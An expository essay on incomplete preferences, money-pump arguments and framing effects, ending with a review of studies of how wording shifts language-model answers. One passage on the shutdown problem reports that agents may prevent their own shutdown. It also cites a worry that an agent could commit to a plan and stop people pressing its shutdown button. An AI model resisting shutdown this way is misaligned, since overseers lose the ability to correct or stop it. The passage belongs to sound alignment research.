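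| 2 | (4, 7.4) | Offer 3, and so (5, 5) | Could go either way |
| 3 | (5, 5) | Offer 4 | Accepts |
| 4 | (5, 4.9) | Keeps (4, 7.6) | Could go either way |

At offer 4 the buyer does not rank the two laptops, so they might end up with either (5, 4.9) or (4, 7.6). The first is worse than the (5, 5) available at offer 3 and the second is no better, so a cautious buyer accepts offer 3. By the same reasoning, the buyer accepts (4, 7.5) at offer 1, because refusing might lead to (4, 7.4), which is worse, or to (5, 5), which is no better. Yet the buyer could have kept (4, 7.6) without giving anything up by refusing every offer.

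This version is stronger because the buyer's preferences and caution together require the losing choice. But it assumes that the buyer considers only what is still available.

### Two ways to avoid the loss

In *The Rationality of Choice*, a chapter of his book, Mandler argues that agents with incomplete preferences can protect themselves by keeping what they have unless someone offers them an unambiguously better option. A buyer who does this refuses to swap A for B, so the dealer never gets to offer A−. The buyer also refuses all four offers in Gustafsson's longer sequence, since none of them is better than A.

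Mandler thinks this policy explains the endowment effect as a consequence of rationality rather than a breach of it. The policy can also make harmless behaviour look incoherent. A buyer who follows it will keep A− when offered B and keep B when offered A, but will always take A over A−. An observer who treated each choice as a preference would see a cycle of the kind Mandler had called rational in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005). The buyer loses nothing, because the choices begin from different starting points and don't form a series of trades.

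The policy works only if there is a status quo. Someone choosing between two new laptops has none, and if a shop presents one of them as the default, following the default lets the shop influence the choice through framing.

Thornley's policy, which doesn't need a starting point, is that an agent never chooses an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. The buyer may still swap A for B, but has then turned down A and so must refuse A−. Refusing A− doesn't go against the buyer's preferences, because the buyer has no ranking between B and A−.

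Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the policy ruled out B because the agent had turned down A, which it prefers to B, and left only C, which it likes less than B. By transitivity, the agent would also prefer A to C. But an agent that looked ahead would have seen that every option after A was worse than A, so it would not have turned A down.

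The policy also prevents the longer pump. A buyer who has refused (4, 7.5) will not later accept (4, 7.4), and a buyer who has refused (5, 5) will not accept (5, 4.9). Refusing offer 1 can therefore lead only to (5, 5) or to keeping (4, 7.6). Keeping (4, 7.6) is better than getting (4, 7.5), and (5, 5) is not worse, so even a cautious buyer now has a reason to refuse.

Gustafsson would say that this buyer is honouring a sunk cost. He thinks that once A is gone, having given it up is irrelevant to the choice between B and A−. He makes the same objection to resolute choice, but it seems weaker against Thornley's agent. A resolute agent with cyclic preferences has to act against what it prefers at the time, whereas Thornley's agent uses its history only to decide between options that its preferences leave open. If Thornley's agent may decide by tossing a coin, it is hard to see why it may not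 consider what it gave up.

This dispute also affects other requirements. As Thornley notes, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, although his argument against cycles does not. Thornley also rejects the claim, often made by writers on AI, that some theorem shows agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about exploitation. The complete class theorem, which these writers also cite, concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

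### Do the gaps close over time?

Critics reply that an agent with such a policy gradually fills in its preferences. After trading A for B, Thornley's buyer will reliably choose B over A−, so if preferring B just means reliably choosing it, the buyer now prefers B. On a stricter definition, someone who prefers B would also take opportunities to make B more likely and A− less likely, which Thornley's policy doesn't require. But this distinction may not matter to someone who wants to predict the buyer's next choice.

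John Wentworth and David Lorell go further in *Why Not Subagents?*, arguing that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them in advance. Wentworth had defended the opposite view four years earlier. In their example, two friends share a pizza and exchange it for another only when both agree. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one ranks anchovy above both and the other ranks it below both. The pair therefore refuses to exchange mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni.

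A simple case shows what they lose by this. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. They will then get one offer, of anchovy if they have mushroom or of pepperoni if they have anchovy.

| | If they start with mushroom | If they start with anchovy |
|---|---|---|
| They refuse the offer | Mushroom | Anchovy |
| They agree beforehand to accept it | Anchovy | Pepperoni |

The agreement leaves the chance of anchovy at 50% and replaces a 50% chance of mushroom with a 50% chance of pepperoni, which both friends like better. When the offers are less evenly balanced, Wentworth and Lorell have the friends randomise their commitments so that the chance of anchovy stays the same. In effect, the pair adopts a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

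This is a good objection to always keeping the status quo, because that policy can miss gains that appear only when one considers several possible trades together. But it doesn't show that every capable agent will complete its preferences. The friends must agree about which offers are likely, and in the basic version they look ahead when making the agreement but not when trading. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge these limits and present the argument as a sketch.

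Sami Petersen gives a formal answer in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen's agent compares whole plans, discards any that are worse than another plan it has or previously had, and picks freely among the rest. Petersen proves that this agent avoids dominated plans, even when chance affects the results. If no new options appear, its choices never close a gap. If unforeseen options appear, some gaps can close, but Petersen shows that others stay open however many choices the agent makes.

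That guarantee assumes that options fall into separate groups, with every pair inside a group ranked and no pair from different groups ranked. The laptop buyer's preferences don't have this structure, because (4, 6) is worse than both (5, 5) and (4, 7.5), which are not ranked against each other. So the guarantee doesn't cover ordinary cases of imprecise weights.

A commenter on Petersen's article objected that the agent still completes its preferences, but does so all at once when it picks a plan. From then on it acts as if it had a complete ranking that favours the plan. Petersen answers that predicting an agent's behaviour doesn't show that it had a preference. A hungry and thirsty mule may be unable to compare hay with water. Once it starts walking, we can tell which it will reach, but its choice was still arbitrary. Petersen seems right about the mule's preferences, but the commenter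 is right that people dealing with an agent often care more about what it will do after it has chosen.

Some AI theorists want agents to have lasting preference gaps because these could help keep agents from resisting or causing their own shutdown. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains, Thornley showed that under several standard conditions, including transitivity and menu independence, agents tend to prevent their own shutdown if they expect to achieve more by staying on, and to cause it if they expect to achieve more by being off. Thornley has proposed building agents that have gaps between being shut down and staying on, since a gap can survive small advantages on either side that would break exact indifference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds strict priorities, which no amount of a less important good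 can outweigh, to describe a robot that is useful and still lets people shut it down. Wentworth and Lorell's argument threatens such proposals because an agent that completed its preferences might acquire a preference about shutdown. The commenter on Petersen's article worried that even an agent that kept its gaps might commit itself to a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then stop people from pressing it.

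### Comparing policies for arbitrary choices

In *Choices without preferences*, Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie divide the theory of rational choice into two parts. Preference theory deals with how an agent ranks its options, and what they call implementation theory deals with how it should choose when the ranking leaves the choice open. If two agents have the same incomplete preferences, one can therefore satisfy them better than the other because it has a better policy for making these choices.

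They tested three policies in computer simulations. Each good had two attributes, scored from 0 to 1, and an agent preferred one good to another only if it was at least as good on both attributes and better on one. Each agent held two goods. In each of 50 rounds, it could exchange one of them, selected at random, for a randomly generated good. All the agents followed their preferences when these settled the matter. The policies covered the other offers:

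- **Random choice:** the agent accepts or refuses at random.
- **Status-quo keeping:** the agent refuses.
- **Following precedents:** the agent treats its past choices as if they were preferences, does whatever follows from them, and chooses at random only when nothing follows.

The researchers gave two agents with different policies the same series of offers, and repeated this a million times for each pair of policies. They counted how often one agent's goods were clearly better than the other's, meaning that the goods could be paired so that each of the winner's was at least as good as its counterpart and at least one was better.

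| Policies compared | When agents never forget a precedent |
|---|---|
| Precedents and random choice | Precedents often do clearly better, random choice never does |
| Status quo and random choice | Status quo often does clearly better, random choice does so 0.24% of the time |
| Precedents and status quo | Precedents do clearly better 0.34% of the time, status quo never does |

Choosing at random does badly because the agent can trade down in two steps, as the laptop buyer did. Keeping the status quo prevents that but occasionally misses a gain. Suppose an office owns two laptops, (5, 5) and (4, 7.5). A dealer offers (4, 7.6) for the first and then (5, 5.1) for the second. Neither offer is ranked against the laptop it would replace, so a manager who keeps the status quo refuses both. Accepting both would have given the office a better version of each laptop. No manager with a complete ranking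 could consistently refuse both, because the two refusals together imply that (5, 5) is at least as good as (5, 5.1).

The results change when agents can forget precedents. When each precedent had a 1% chance of disappearing in each round, agents that kept the status quo sometimes did clearly better than agents that followed precedents. At 10%, this advantage was much larger, and following precedents also lost some of its advantage over random choice. Forgetting matters because an agent that has lost its precedents can make new arbitrary choices that conflict with its old ones, while keeping the status quo doesn't require remembering past choices.

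The results depend on the set-up, in which the offers were random rather than chosen by a dealer trying to exploit the agent. Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie also warn against using the comparisons to rank the policies, because one policy might often beat a second, and the second a third, even though the first never beats the third.

They suggest a simpler way to keep precedents by storing only the lowest and highest weights that fit past choices. The laptop buyer starts with a range from 2 to 3. Choosing (5, 5) over (4, 7.5) raises the lower limit to 2.5. The buyer can later choose (4, 7.6) over (5, 5), which reduces the upper limit to 2.6. But a buyer who first chooses (5, 5) over (4, 7.6) has to use a weight of at least 2.6, and so can't then choose (4, 7.5) over (5, 5), which would need a weight of at most 2.5. This blocks the dealer's two-step trade.

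The critics are right that gaps close under this policy, since every arbitrary choice can narrow the range. But where the range ends up depends on the order and wording of the choices. If the first advertisement stressed battery life, the buyer may keep favouring battery life in later purchases. Those purchases will be consistent with each other, but this doesn't show that the buyer valued battery life so highly to begin with.

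A language model that starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones can't follow the precedents set in them. If it has to make many related choices, it would do better to keep the status quo where there is one, or to use a fixed weight set by the developer.

### When harmless choices add up to a loss

When two options are unranked and nothing better is available, letting the wording decide between them does no harm in a single choice. Sher and McKenzie call such framing effects normatively neutral, but add that repeated choices raise subtler issues. In the dealer's trades, for example, harm arises because the agent gives up in one choice what it gained in another.

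Harm can also arise without trading. Suppose a purchasing system chooses laptops for two employees at a company. For one employee it can buy (5, 5) or (4, 7.6), and it buys (5, 5) after reading a description that stresses battery life. For the other it can buy (5, 5) or (4, 7.5), and it buys (4, 7.5) after reading a description that stresses speed. Each choice is defensible on its own, but the opposite choices would have given the company (4, 7.6) and (5, 5), which is better overall if it doesn't matter who gets which laptop.

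Switching between the same two options isn't enough to cause such a loss. Imagine a health ministry that has no preference between the sure program and the gamble in the disease problem, and faces two outbreaks of the same size. If the wording leads it to choose the sure program for one and the gamble for the other, it does no worse overall than if it had made the opposite choices. But suppose the sure program would save 210 people in the first outbreak and 200 in the second, the gamble is the same in both, and the ministry still has no preference in either case. If the wording leads it to gamble in the first outbreak and take the sure program in the second, it saves ten fewer people than the opposite choices would have saved at the same risk. The ministry can avoid this without deciding in advance how to weigh certainty against risk, as long as it lets its first choice constrain its second.

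## The view that one outcome can be valued under two descriptions

Unlike the laptop buyer, who had no preference between two machines, Agamemnon, the king in Aeschylus's tragedy, seems to have two conflicting preferences. His fleet is waiting to sail against Troy, but the goddess Artemis has sent winds that keep it in harbour, and a seer tells him that the winds will drop only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. He prefers the sacrifice to failing his ships and his people when he thinks of it as following Artemis's will, but he would rather fail them when he thinks of it as murdering his daughter, even though he knows all along that it is the same act.

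Bermúdez argues in the book *Frame It Again* (2020) and the article *Rational framing effects* (2022) that an agent who values one outcome differently under two descriptions can be fully rational, because each description brings out a real reason. Agamemnon has duties as a commander and as a father, and he would understand his situation worse if he ignored either. His preferences violate extensionality, Arrow's version of description invariance, a principle that Bermúdez calls "almost unquestioned" and wants to challenge.

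### Quasi-cyclical preferences

An agent has quasi-cyclical preferences, in Bermúdez's term, if it prefers A to B and B to C while knowing that A and C are one outcome under two descriptions. Agamemnon, for example, prefers following Artemis's will (A) to failing the fleet (B), and failing the fleet to murdering Iphigenia (C). Bermúdez finds the same pattern in Macbeth, who prefers bravely taking the throne to doing his feudal duty, and doing his feudal duty to murdering the king.

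This differs from an ordinary cycle. The candidate who preferred contract A to B, B to C and C to A was comparing three different contracts, and those preferences were cyclic however anyone described the contracts. Agamemnon has only two options, under three descriptions. If we treat the descriptions as separate items, he ranks obedience above failing the fleet and failing the fleet above murder, which doesn't violate transitivity.

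Agamemnon's preferences conflict only when we substitute one description for the other. He prefers failing the fleet to murdering his daughter, and murdering his daughter is following Artemis's will, so he would have to prefer failing the fleet to following Artemis's will. But he also prefers following Artemis's will to failing the fleet. Standard theory can't represent both preferences, because it gives each outcome a single utility, and killing his daughter would need a utility both higher and lower than that of failing the fleet.

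The example depends on Agamemnon knowing that both descriptions apply to the same outcome. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and would have been horrified to marry his mother, but he didn't know that they were the same woman. Standard theory can explain Oedipus's preferences by his false beliefs, but it can't explain Agamemnon's that way.

Bermúdez defends framing effects only when the agent reflects on a description and finds a reason in it. He does not defend the effect in the disease problem, where he thinks the wording simply primes people to be cautious about gains and bold about losses. The cases he defends include Agamemnon's, but also much less dramatic ones. Someone who has planned to run before work may prefer staying in bed to going for a run, yet prefer sticking to the plan to staying in bed. Sticking to the plan is going for a run, and thinking of the run as sticking to the plan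 can be a sensible method of self-control.

### Does the argument need the experiments?

Several of the 27 commentaries published with Bermúdez's article question whether he has found any rational violation of extensionality. Mandel objects that experimenters never showed that their paired descriptions were equivalent, since people may read "200" as "at least 200".

This objection damages any argument that starts from the disease problem, but Bermúdez's main cases don't depend on how people read numbers. He specifies that Agamemnon knows there is only one act. However, his best evidence comes from literature and everyday reflection, which can show that such preferences are possible but not how many real framing effects they explain.

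Mandel's concern about equivalence matters in the Agamemnon case because "Agamemnon follows Artemis's will" and "Agamemnon murders his daughter" are not logically equivalent. They describe the same act only because of what Artemis demanded, and she might have asked for a goat instead. Each description also mentions a fact that the other omits. By contrast, anyone who knows a treatment's survival rate can calculate its mortality rate. So even if Agamemnon is rational, that is no reason to think it rational for a patient to accept a treatment at "85% survival" and refuse it at "15% mortality".

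### Preferences over framed outcomes

We could remove the contradiction by saying that Agamemnon's preferences apply to outcomes together with their descriptions. The sacrifice described as obedience and the sacrifice described as murder would then be different objects of preference. One commentary states its objection in its title, *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*. The move is indeed too easy, because it would equally excuse a shopper who prefers "75% lean" beef to chicken and chicken to "25% fat" beef, even if the shopper knew that the labels meant the same thing and that a computer had picked between them at random.

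Bermúdez answers that a frame must bring out a reason and not merely prompt a reaction. That rules out the shopper, but it also means that the reasons alone justify the preferences. Attaching descriptions to outcomes only records that the agent responds to those descriptions.

*Ceteris paribus preferences, rational farming effects, and the extensionality principle* (2022) is more favorable to including frames. It argues that if frames are among the things an agent chooses, we can accept rational framing effects and keep extensionality. This works well for the runner, who can decide how to think about the run and may enjoy it more, or build a stronger habit, by thinking of it as keeping a commitment. It works badly for Agamemnon, who can't choose the obedience without the killing, because Iphigenia dies whichever way he thinks about it. Gustafsson's rule, that two outcomes differ only if a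 rational agent may care about the difference, gives the same result in both cases.

The same commentary suggests that seemingly quasi-cyclical preferences are ceteris paribus preferences, which hold when everything else is equal. On this reading, Agamemnon prefers obeying Artemis to failing his fleet, and failing his fleet to killing his daughter, in each case if nothing else is at stake. Someone with a consistent ranking can have both preferences, just as someone can prefer cheap flights to expensive ones and direct flights to indirect ones. Neither flight preference alone determines whether to choose a cheap flight with two stops over an expensive direct one.

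Bermúdez would presumably reply that this understates Agamemnon's predicament, since Agamemnon faces the actual sacrifice, not a simplified case, and sees it both ways. But suppose each of his preferences were his judgment of the actual choice, with everything taken into account. Someone could then collect fees from him by alternating the two descriptions, but only if he forgot one whenever he heard the other. If he keeps both in mind, he learns nothing new from a reminder and has no reason to pay. But then each preference reflects how strongly the choice matters to him in one respect, not his judgment of the whole choice.

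### Conflicting values

Sher and McKenzie agree with Bermúdez that framing effects can be rational, but trace them to incomplete preferences. Description invariance concerns the wording an agent is given. Bermúdez's examples mostly concern what Sher and McKenzie call the conceptual frame, which is the agent's own understanding of the options, values and reasons. The wording may influence that understanding but doesn't determine it.

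The laptop buyer's preferences had gaps because no exact weight for battery life was correct. Agamemnon's have a gap because he accepts two conflicting ways of valuing what he does, though each is clear enough by itself. As a commander he ranks the sacrifice above refusing, and as a father he ranks it below. He has no higher principle for choosing between these rankings, so there may be no fact about which option he prefers overall.

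Sher and McKenzie give the example of a student who asked the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre for advice during the German occupation of France. The student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and his mother lived alone with him and depended on him. He could stay with her or leave to join the Free French forces. His duties as a son favoured staying, and his duties as a citizen favoured leaving. Sartre thought that no general moral rule could settle the choice. Kant's instruction never to treat people merely as means did not help, because the student might treat those who were fighting as means if he stayed, and his mother as a means if he left.

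Their account also makes sense of Bermúdez's use of frames in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. For example, two neighbours deciding whether to help with a shared project may each think of the result as "what I get" (Bermúdez's I-frame) or "what we get" (the we-frame).

| What they do | Money received | Value in the I-frame | Value in the we-frame |
|---|---|---|---|
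| Both help | $3 each | 3 to each | 6 to each |
| One helps | $0 to the helper, $4 to the other | 0 to the helper, 4 to the other | 4 to each |
| Neither helps | $1 each | 1 to each | 2 to each |

In the I-frame, refusing to help is better whatever the neighbour does, since it pays $4 rather than $3 if the neighbour helps and $1 rather than $0 if the neighbour refuses. Both neighbours therefore refuse and get $1 each, although they could have had $3 each by helping. In the we-frame, helping is always better, because it raises their combined total from $2 to $4 if the other refuses and from $4 to $6 if the other helps.

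The numbers in a game are supposed to represent what the players value, not the money itself. Sher and McKenzie point out that if a player hasn't settled how to weigh the two perspectives, the same payments don't yet determine a single set of values, or therefore a single game. The neighbours may settle the conflict in favour of the we-frame partly because that gives a better game. But a neighbour who adopts the we-frame while the other keeps to the I-frame will end up with nothing.

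Bermúdez could insist that someone like Agamemnon has two firm preferences, while Sher and McKenzie think he lacks one. Some of this disagreement is about the word "preference". Agamemnon has two preferences if the word means a firm evaluation from one point of view, but he may have none if it means his ranking after considering everything. The second meaning is more useful for judging a choice, because he can't carry out a separate act for each point of view.

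Both sides agree that before choosing, Agamemnon has to understand the sacrifice as a commander and as a father, and see where the two perspectives agree and where they conflict. Sher and McKenzie cautiously suggest that some framing effects may be a sign of this ability. They also admit that nobody has a good formal theory of what should happen next. The leading models assume complete preferences, so they apply only after the agent has reconciled its values.

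### When the description is part of what we judge

Moral philosophers have long let the way an outcome is described affect how they judge it. *Quasi-cyclical preferences in the ethics of Plato, Aristotle, and Kant* (2022) suggests that many of them might be surprised by Bermúdez's claim that extensionality is almost unquestioned. In Kantian ethics, an agent can rationally value an outcome differently depending on the maxim, or personal principle of action, that it falls under. In the virtue ethics of Plato and Aristotle, the character trait that an act expresses can make a similar difference.

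Kant's best-known example is a shopkeeper who charges an inexperienced customer the fair price. The shopkeeper may do this out of honesty or because a good reputation brings in business, but Kant thinks only the honest motive gives the act moral worth. The maxim behind an act can also decide whether it is permissible. Kant allows someone to borrow money with a promise to repay it, but not if the borrower already intends to break the promise. Aristotle similarly distinguishes someone who spends lavishly for a noble purpose from someone who does so to show off.

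These changes of description change the right verdict because they state different facts. The shopkeeper's motive is a fact, just as the price is. Two shopkeepers with identical accounts can act on different maxims, so that "charged a fair price out of honesty" is true of only one of them. Kantians and virtue ethicists can therefore deny that only visible results matter and still require the verdict to stay the same when every fact, including the motive, is the same.

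If people could pick any true description of an act as its maxim, they could justify almost anything. A liar, for example, could describe a lie as protecting a friend's feelings. Elizabeth Anscombe made this criticism of Kant in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), arguing that his test of maxims is useless without a rule about which descriptions of an act are relevant. One way to limit the choice of description is to ask what the agent would have done if a given feature of the situation had been absent. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices but would overcharge if no one could find out is not acting on a maxim of honesty.

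### Reasons and tone

A redescription gives a moral reason if it adds a fact that matters by the standards being applied. Many redescriptions give no such reason, though some of them seem to.

| Description | Redescription | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| She kept the money | She kept the money she had promised to return | There is now a promise, which is a reason against keeping it |
| He gave $1,000 to a hospital | He gave $1,000 to a hospital to impress his boss | The motive affects what the gift shows about him, but not how much it helps patients |
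| The company dismissed 40 people | The company let 40 people go | Only the tone |
| He reported a colleague's fraud | He informed on a colleague | The new wording suggests disloyalty, which is a reason only if he owed the colleague his silence |
| Agamemnon killed his daughter | Agamemnon murdered his daughter | "Murdered" says that the killing was wrong, which is the question he has to decide |

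The last two rows show why Bermúdez's literary examples are harder to assess than they look. "Murder" and "bravely" are already partly evaluative. Someone who uses such a word needs to say which facts justify it, because the word can't count as a reason in addition to those facts.

To separate reasons from tone, one can write a single description that includes every relevant fact from both versions and replaces words that presuppose the answer. For example, Agamemnon can either kill his daughter, as Artemis demands, so that the fleet can sail, or let her live and abandon the expedition. If someone who understands this approves of the act when "kill" is replaced with "offer up" and condemns it when "kill" is restored, their judgment depends on the tone.

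Bermúdez might object that a neutral summary can hide reasons. A commander who reads that the plan will "kill one person" may register the number without grasping what it means to lose a daughter. This objection is fair, and it is why a complete list of facts can't replace thinking about the choice from each perspective. But after doing so, the agent still has to judge a single act.

### Considering both descriptions

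An agent that knows both descriptions should therefore consider both before it judges. If Agamemnon approves the sacrifice after thinking only about the fleet, he has ignored a reason he accepts. He should consider the descriptions he knows to be relevant and, when the stakes are this high, perhaps others he could easily find, but he need not search for every possible description, since there are endlessly many.

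Agamemnon's final verdict also shouldn't depend on which description came first. Suppose a priest talks to him about Artemis and his wife then talks to him about Iphigenia. If they had spoken in the opposite order, he would have had the same facts and reasons. If he would condemn the sacrifice in one case and approve it in the other, then either he failed to consider one description properly or the order itself influenced him, as it sometimes influences language models. The order should affect his verdict only if it gave him information, for instance if the priest always began with the consideration he thought most important.

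This requirement applies even if Agamemnon's values leave the two options unranked. He should then conclude that neither is better overall, whoever speaks last. He must still act, and he may pick either option, even if the last speaker's words determine which. But he would be wrong to declare the sacrifice clearly right if he would have declared it clearly wrong had his wife spoken last.

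## Whether language models respond to wording by inference or by error

A language model may recommend a treatment when one user mentions its survival rate but hesitate when another mentions the equivalent mortality rate. It may have drawn a sound conclusion from the wording, its values may leave the options unranked so that it could pick either without fault, or it may have made a mistake. Its answers look the same in all three cases, so counting how often they change doesn't show which explanation is right. Experimenters can make the problem worse by changing more than the wording, and *Framing Matters* (2026) argues that research on language models tends to confuse framing with persuasion or with differences in the facts.

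### A vote on who survives

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, found one of the largest shifts. They gave 82 models from 11 families two versions of an imaginary vote and ran each version 20 times per model. In the first version, every living human must choose A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if less than 50% of people choose B. In the second version, those who choose B die if more than 50% choose A, but everyone survives if more than 50% choose B. The models had to answer with a single letter, and chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first version and 68.8% with the second.

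Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent, but the texts differ in more than emphasis.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Every living human | Not stated |
| What happens to someone who chooses A | They survive, whatever others do | They survive if B wins, with no promise if A wins |
| What happens if exactly half choose B | The condition for killing B voters isn't met | Not stated |

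A tie is too unlikely to matter much. A more important difference is that only the first version guarantees that A voters survive when A wins. Without that guarantee, a reader can guess that they survive but can't be sure, and safety is the main reason to choose A.

Even with these gaps repaired, the versions would not be information equivalent. Choosing A keeps a voter safe, so the main reason to choose B is to help other B voters reach half. Whether B reaches half depends on how other voters respond to the text, which they have presumably read too. More of them seem likely to choose B after reading a promise that everyone will survive than after reading a warning of death. If the models' answers had been the votes, B would have lost heavily in the first version and won in the second. A model that predicted this could sensibly choose A the first time and B the second. If it was confident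 that B would win, it could also choose either option freely.

The models answered with a single letter, so we can't tell whether any of them reasoned this way. The 64.5-point difference therefore shows how strongly wording can affect models, but not that they made a mistake. The effect varied between families. Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek models went from choosing it 25% of the time to 35%, a difference that chance could explain. Wang and Zhang used a setting that makes a model's answers vary little, so each model's 20 trials are probably nearly identical.

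### Lives, money and gambles

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested models in November 2026 on four problems like the disease problem. The stakes were 600 people, $600,000, 600 pieces of municipal equipment or 600 hectares of land. The safe option saved a third for certain, and the gamble saved everything or nothing. Each problem had a gain version and a loss version, and the models answered without reasoning first.

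Before choosing, a model could sometimes read up to four cards with details such as each option's cost, timing and worst case. The table shows how often each model chose the safe option without cards, and how the gap between the two wordings changed when cards were available.

| Model | Gain wording, no cards | Loss wording, no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, two cards | Gap, four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
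| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 points | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |

Four of the six gaps without cards exceed the 50 points that Tversky and Kahneman found in the original disease problem. But either option may have been an acceptable choice. In two of the problems both options keep 200 units on average, and in the other two the gamble's chance of success lies somewhere between 10% and 50%, so Chandramouli and Gernand make no claim about which choice is better.

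The shift is harder to defend as an inference from the speaker's choice of words, because researchers haven't established what a speaker reveals by describing both options as losses. The models might have misread the numbers, since a description such as "400 people will die for certain" leaves out the other 200, but nobody asked them how many people would survive.

The smaller gaps with cards don't show that better-informed models ignore wording. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble, so they gave the models a new reason to choose the safe option. Four of the models already chose it at least 97% of the time under gain wording, so a push towards it could noticeably raise that rate only under loss wording, which would narrow the gap. More worryingly, after reading four cards, GPT-4o-mini always took the safe option under gain wording but took the gamble 66% of the time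 under loss wording.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, report results that seem more encouraging. Of the 20 models they tested, those trained to reason, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were almost unaffected by whether a choice involved gains or losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were much more sensitive. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused the difference.

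Their measure of consistency, however, is not a test of description invariance. If p(gain) and p(loss) are the probabilities of choosing a given option in the two versions, the score is

1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|.

A model gets a perfect score only if its preference reverses completely. This makes sense if the experimenters turned wins into losses. A model that prefers a 70% chance of winning $100 to a sure $60, because the gamble pays $70 on average, should prefer a sure loss of $60 to a 70% chance of losing $100. But winning $100 and losing $100 are different outcomes, not two descriptions of one outcome. Someone who always avoided risk would take the sure amount both times and score zero without being inconsistent. The result shows that reasoning models come close to maximizing their average payoff, but not how they respond when only the words change.

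### Questions with one right answer

The excuses available in these experiments don't apply when a question has a fixed answer. If one person cleans for 8 hours on Monday, half as long on Wednesday and twice as long on Saturday, the total is 28 hours, whoever asks and whatever they hope to hear. The speaker's phrasing can't be evidence for a different sum, and incomplete preferences can't excuse a different answer because the question isn't about what the model prefers.

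Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, built 300 problems of this type. Each described two people's activities, and the model had to classify the second person's total as more than, equal to or less than the first person's. Some prompts added a leading question or a hint containing one of the words "more", "less" or "equal". The researchers tested large and small models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families in May 2025.

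Researchers measured how often models gave a particular answer when it was wrong. With a neutral question before the problem, the rate of wrongly answering "more" ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 93% for the smallest Qwen model. Hints containing "equal" had an especially strong effect. Models rarely gave "equal" as a wrong answer without such a hint, but with one the rate reached 94% in one case.

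Wrong answers usually shifted towards the word in the prompt, but not always. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrongly answered "more" 26% of the time after a neutral direct question, but only 20% of the time when the question contained "more". The rate was highest, at 51%, after a hint containing "less" (with the hint placed first). So the model was not simply repeating the word in the prompt.

Someone who couldn't do the sum might reasonably treat a hint as evidence about the result. That would excuse the guess, but not the failure to do the sum when the prompt gives enough information for it. The scoring may also have missed what the models meant. When Shafiei and colleagues asked for reasoning and an answer in a fixed data format, some models did the sum correctly but described it from the other person's side, reporting that the first person had spent less when the expected answer was that the second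 had spent more. One-word answers may hide the same misunderstanding, because they don't state who is being compared with whom.

Expert judgment can also establish the right answer, though less firmly than arithmetic can. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) used expert labels for problems in law, medicine and finance. One problem came from a person who wanted to sue a national chain after its local shop closed. A legal expert had classified it as a question about courts. Models were asked in some versions whether it was a courts question, and in others whether it was a consumer question.

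On neutral multiple-choice questions, nine open models were right 55–62% of the time. Wording that favoured the right answer raised this to 70–90%, and with wording that favoured a wrong answer, they were right 48–62% of the time. The neutral questions show how much of the difference came from help and how much from harm. Size also mattered. When the question named a category, Mistral 7B was right 88% of the time if the category was correct and 28% if it wasn't, compared with 67% and 61% for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

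Kim and colleagues also report that no model answered every yes/no version of even one story correctly. This is a strict test, because each story came with at least 54 such questions. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get a perfect score on only about 6% of stories. But the tested models were right just 52–61% of the time, little better than guessing. They did better on multiple choice, where they answered every version correctly for 1–35% of stories.

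The legal labels also leave some room for inference. A dispute with a shop could involve both consumer rights and court procedure, and a user who calls it a consumer question may be indicating which they want help with. No such inference could justify a wrong total in the cleaning problem.

Tests of social bias can also have a fixed correct answer. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) used stories that mention people from two social groups without revealing which of them fits the question, so the correct answer is "Unknown" whether the question is negative, neutral or positive. They scored eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Scores are positive when wrong answers tended to follow stereotypes and negative when they tended to go against them.

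Bias was about twice as high on average with negative wording. For example, Llama 3.2 3B's bias score on questions about disability was −13 with neutral or positive wording and 28 with negative wording. Although a negative question and a positive one are different questions, neither supplies the missing facts, so a model that names a group is wrong in both cases.

Positive wording sometimes leads to harmful responses more often than negative wording does. In a separate test on stereotypes, the same Llama model gave harmful responses to 8.8% of positively worded prompts and 3.5% of negatively worded ones. Lim and colleagues suggest that models are less likely to recognise a stereotype when it sounds like praise.

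### What a user hopes and what is true

Requests for advice are more complicated, because the best advice depends partly on what the user wants. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (*Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, October 2026) gave seven models 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, a user was considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The user asked what to do, and wrote either that the investment had a 60% chance of leading to a positive financial outcome or that it had a 40% chance of not leading to one.

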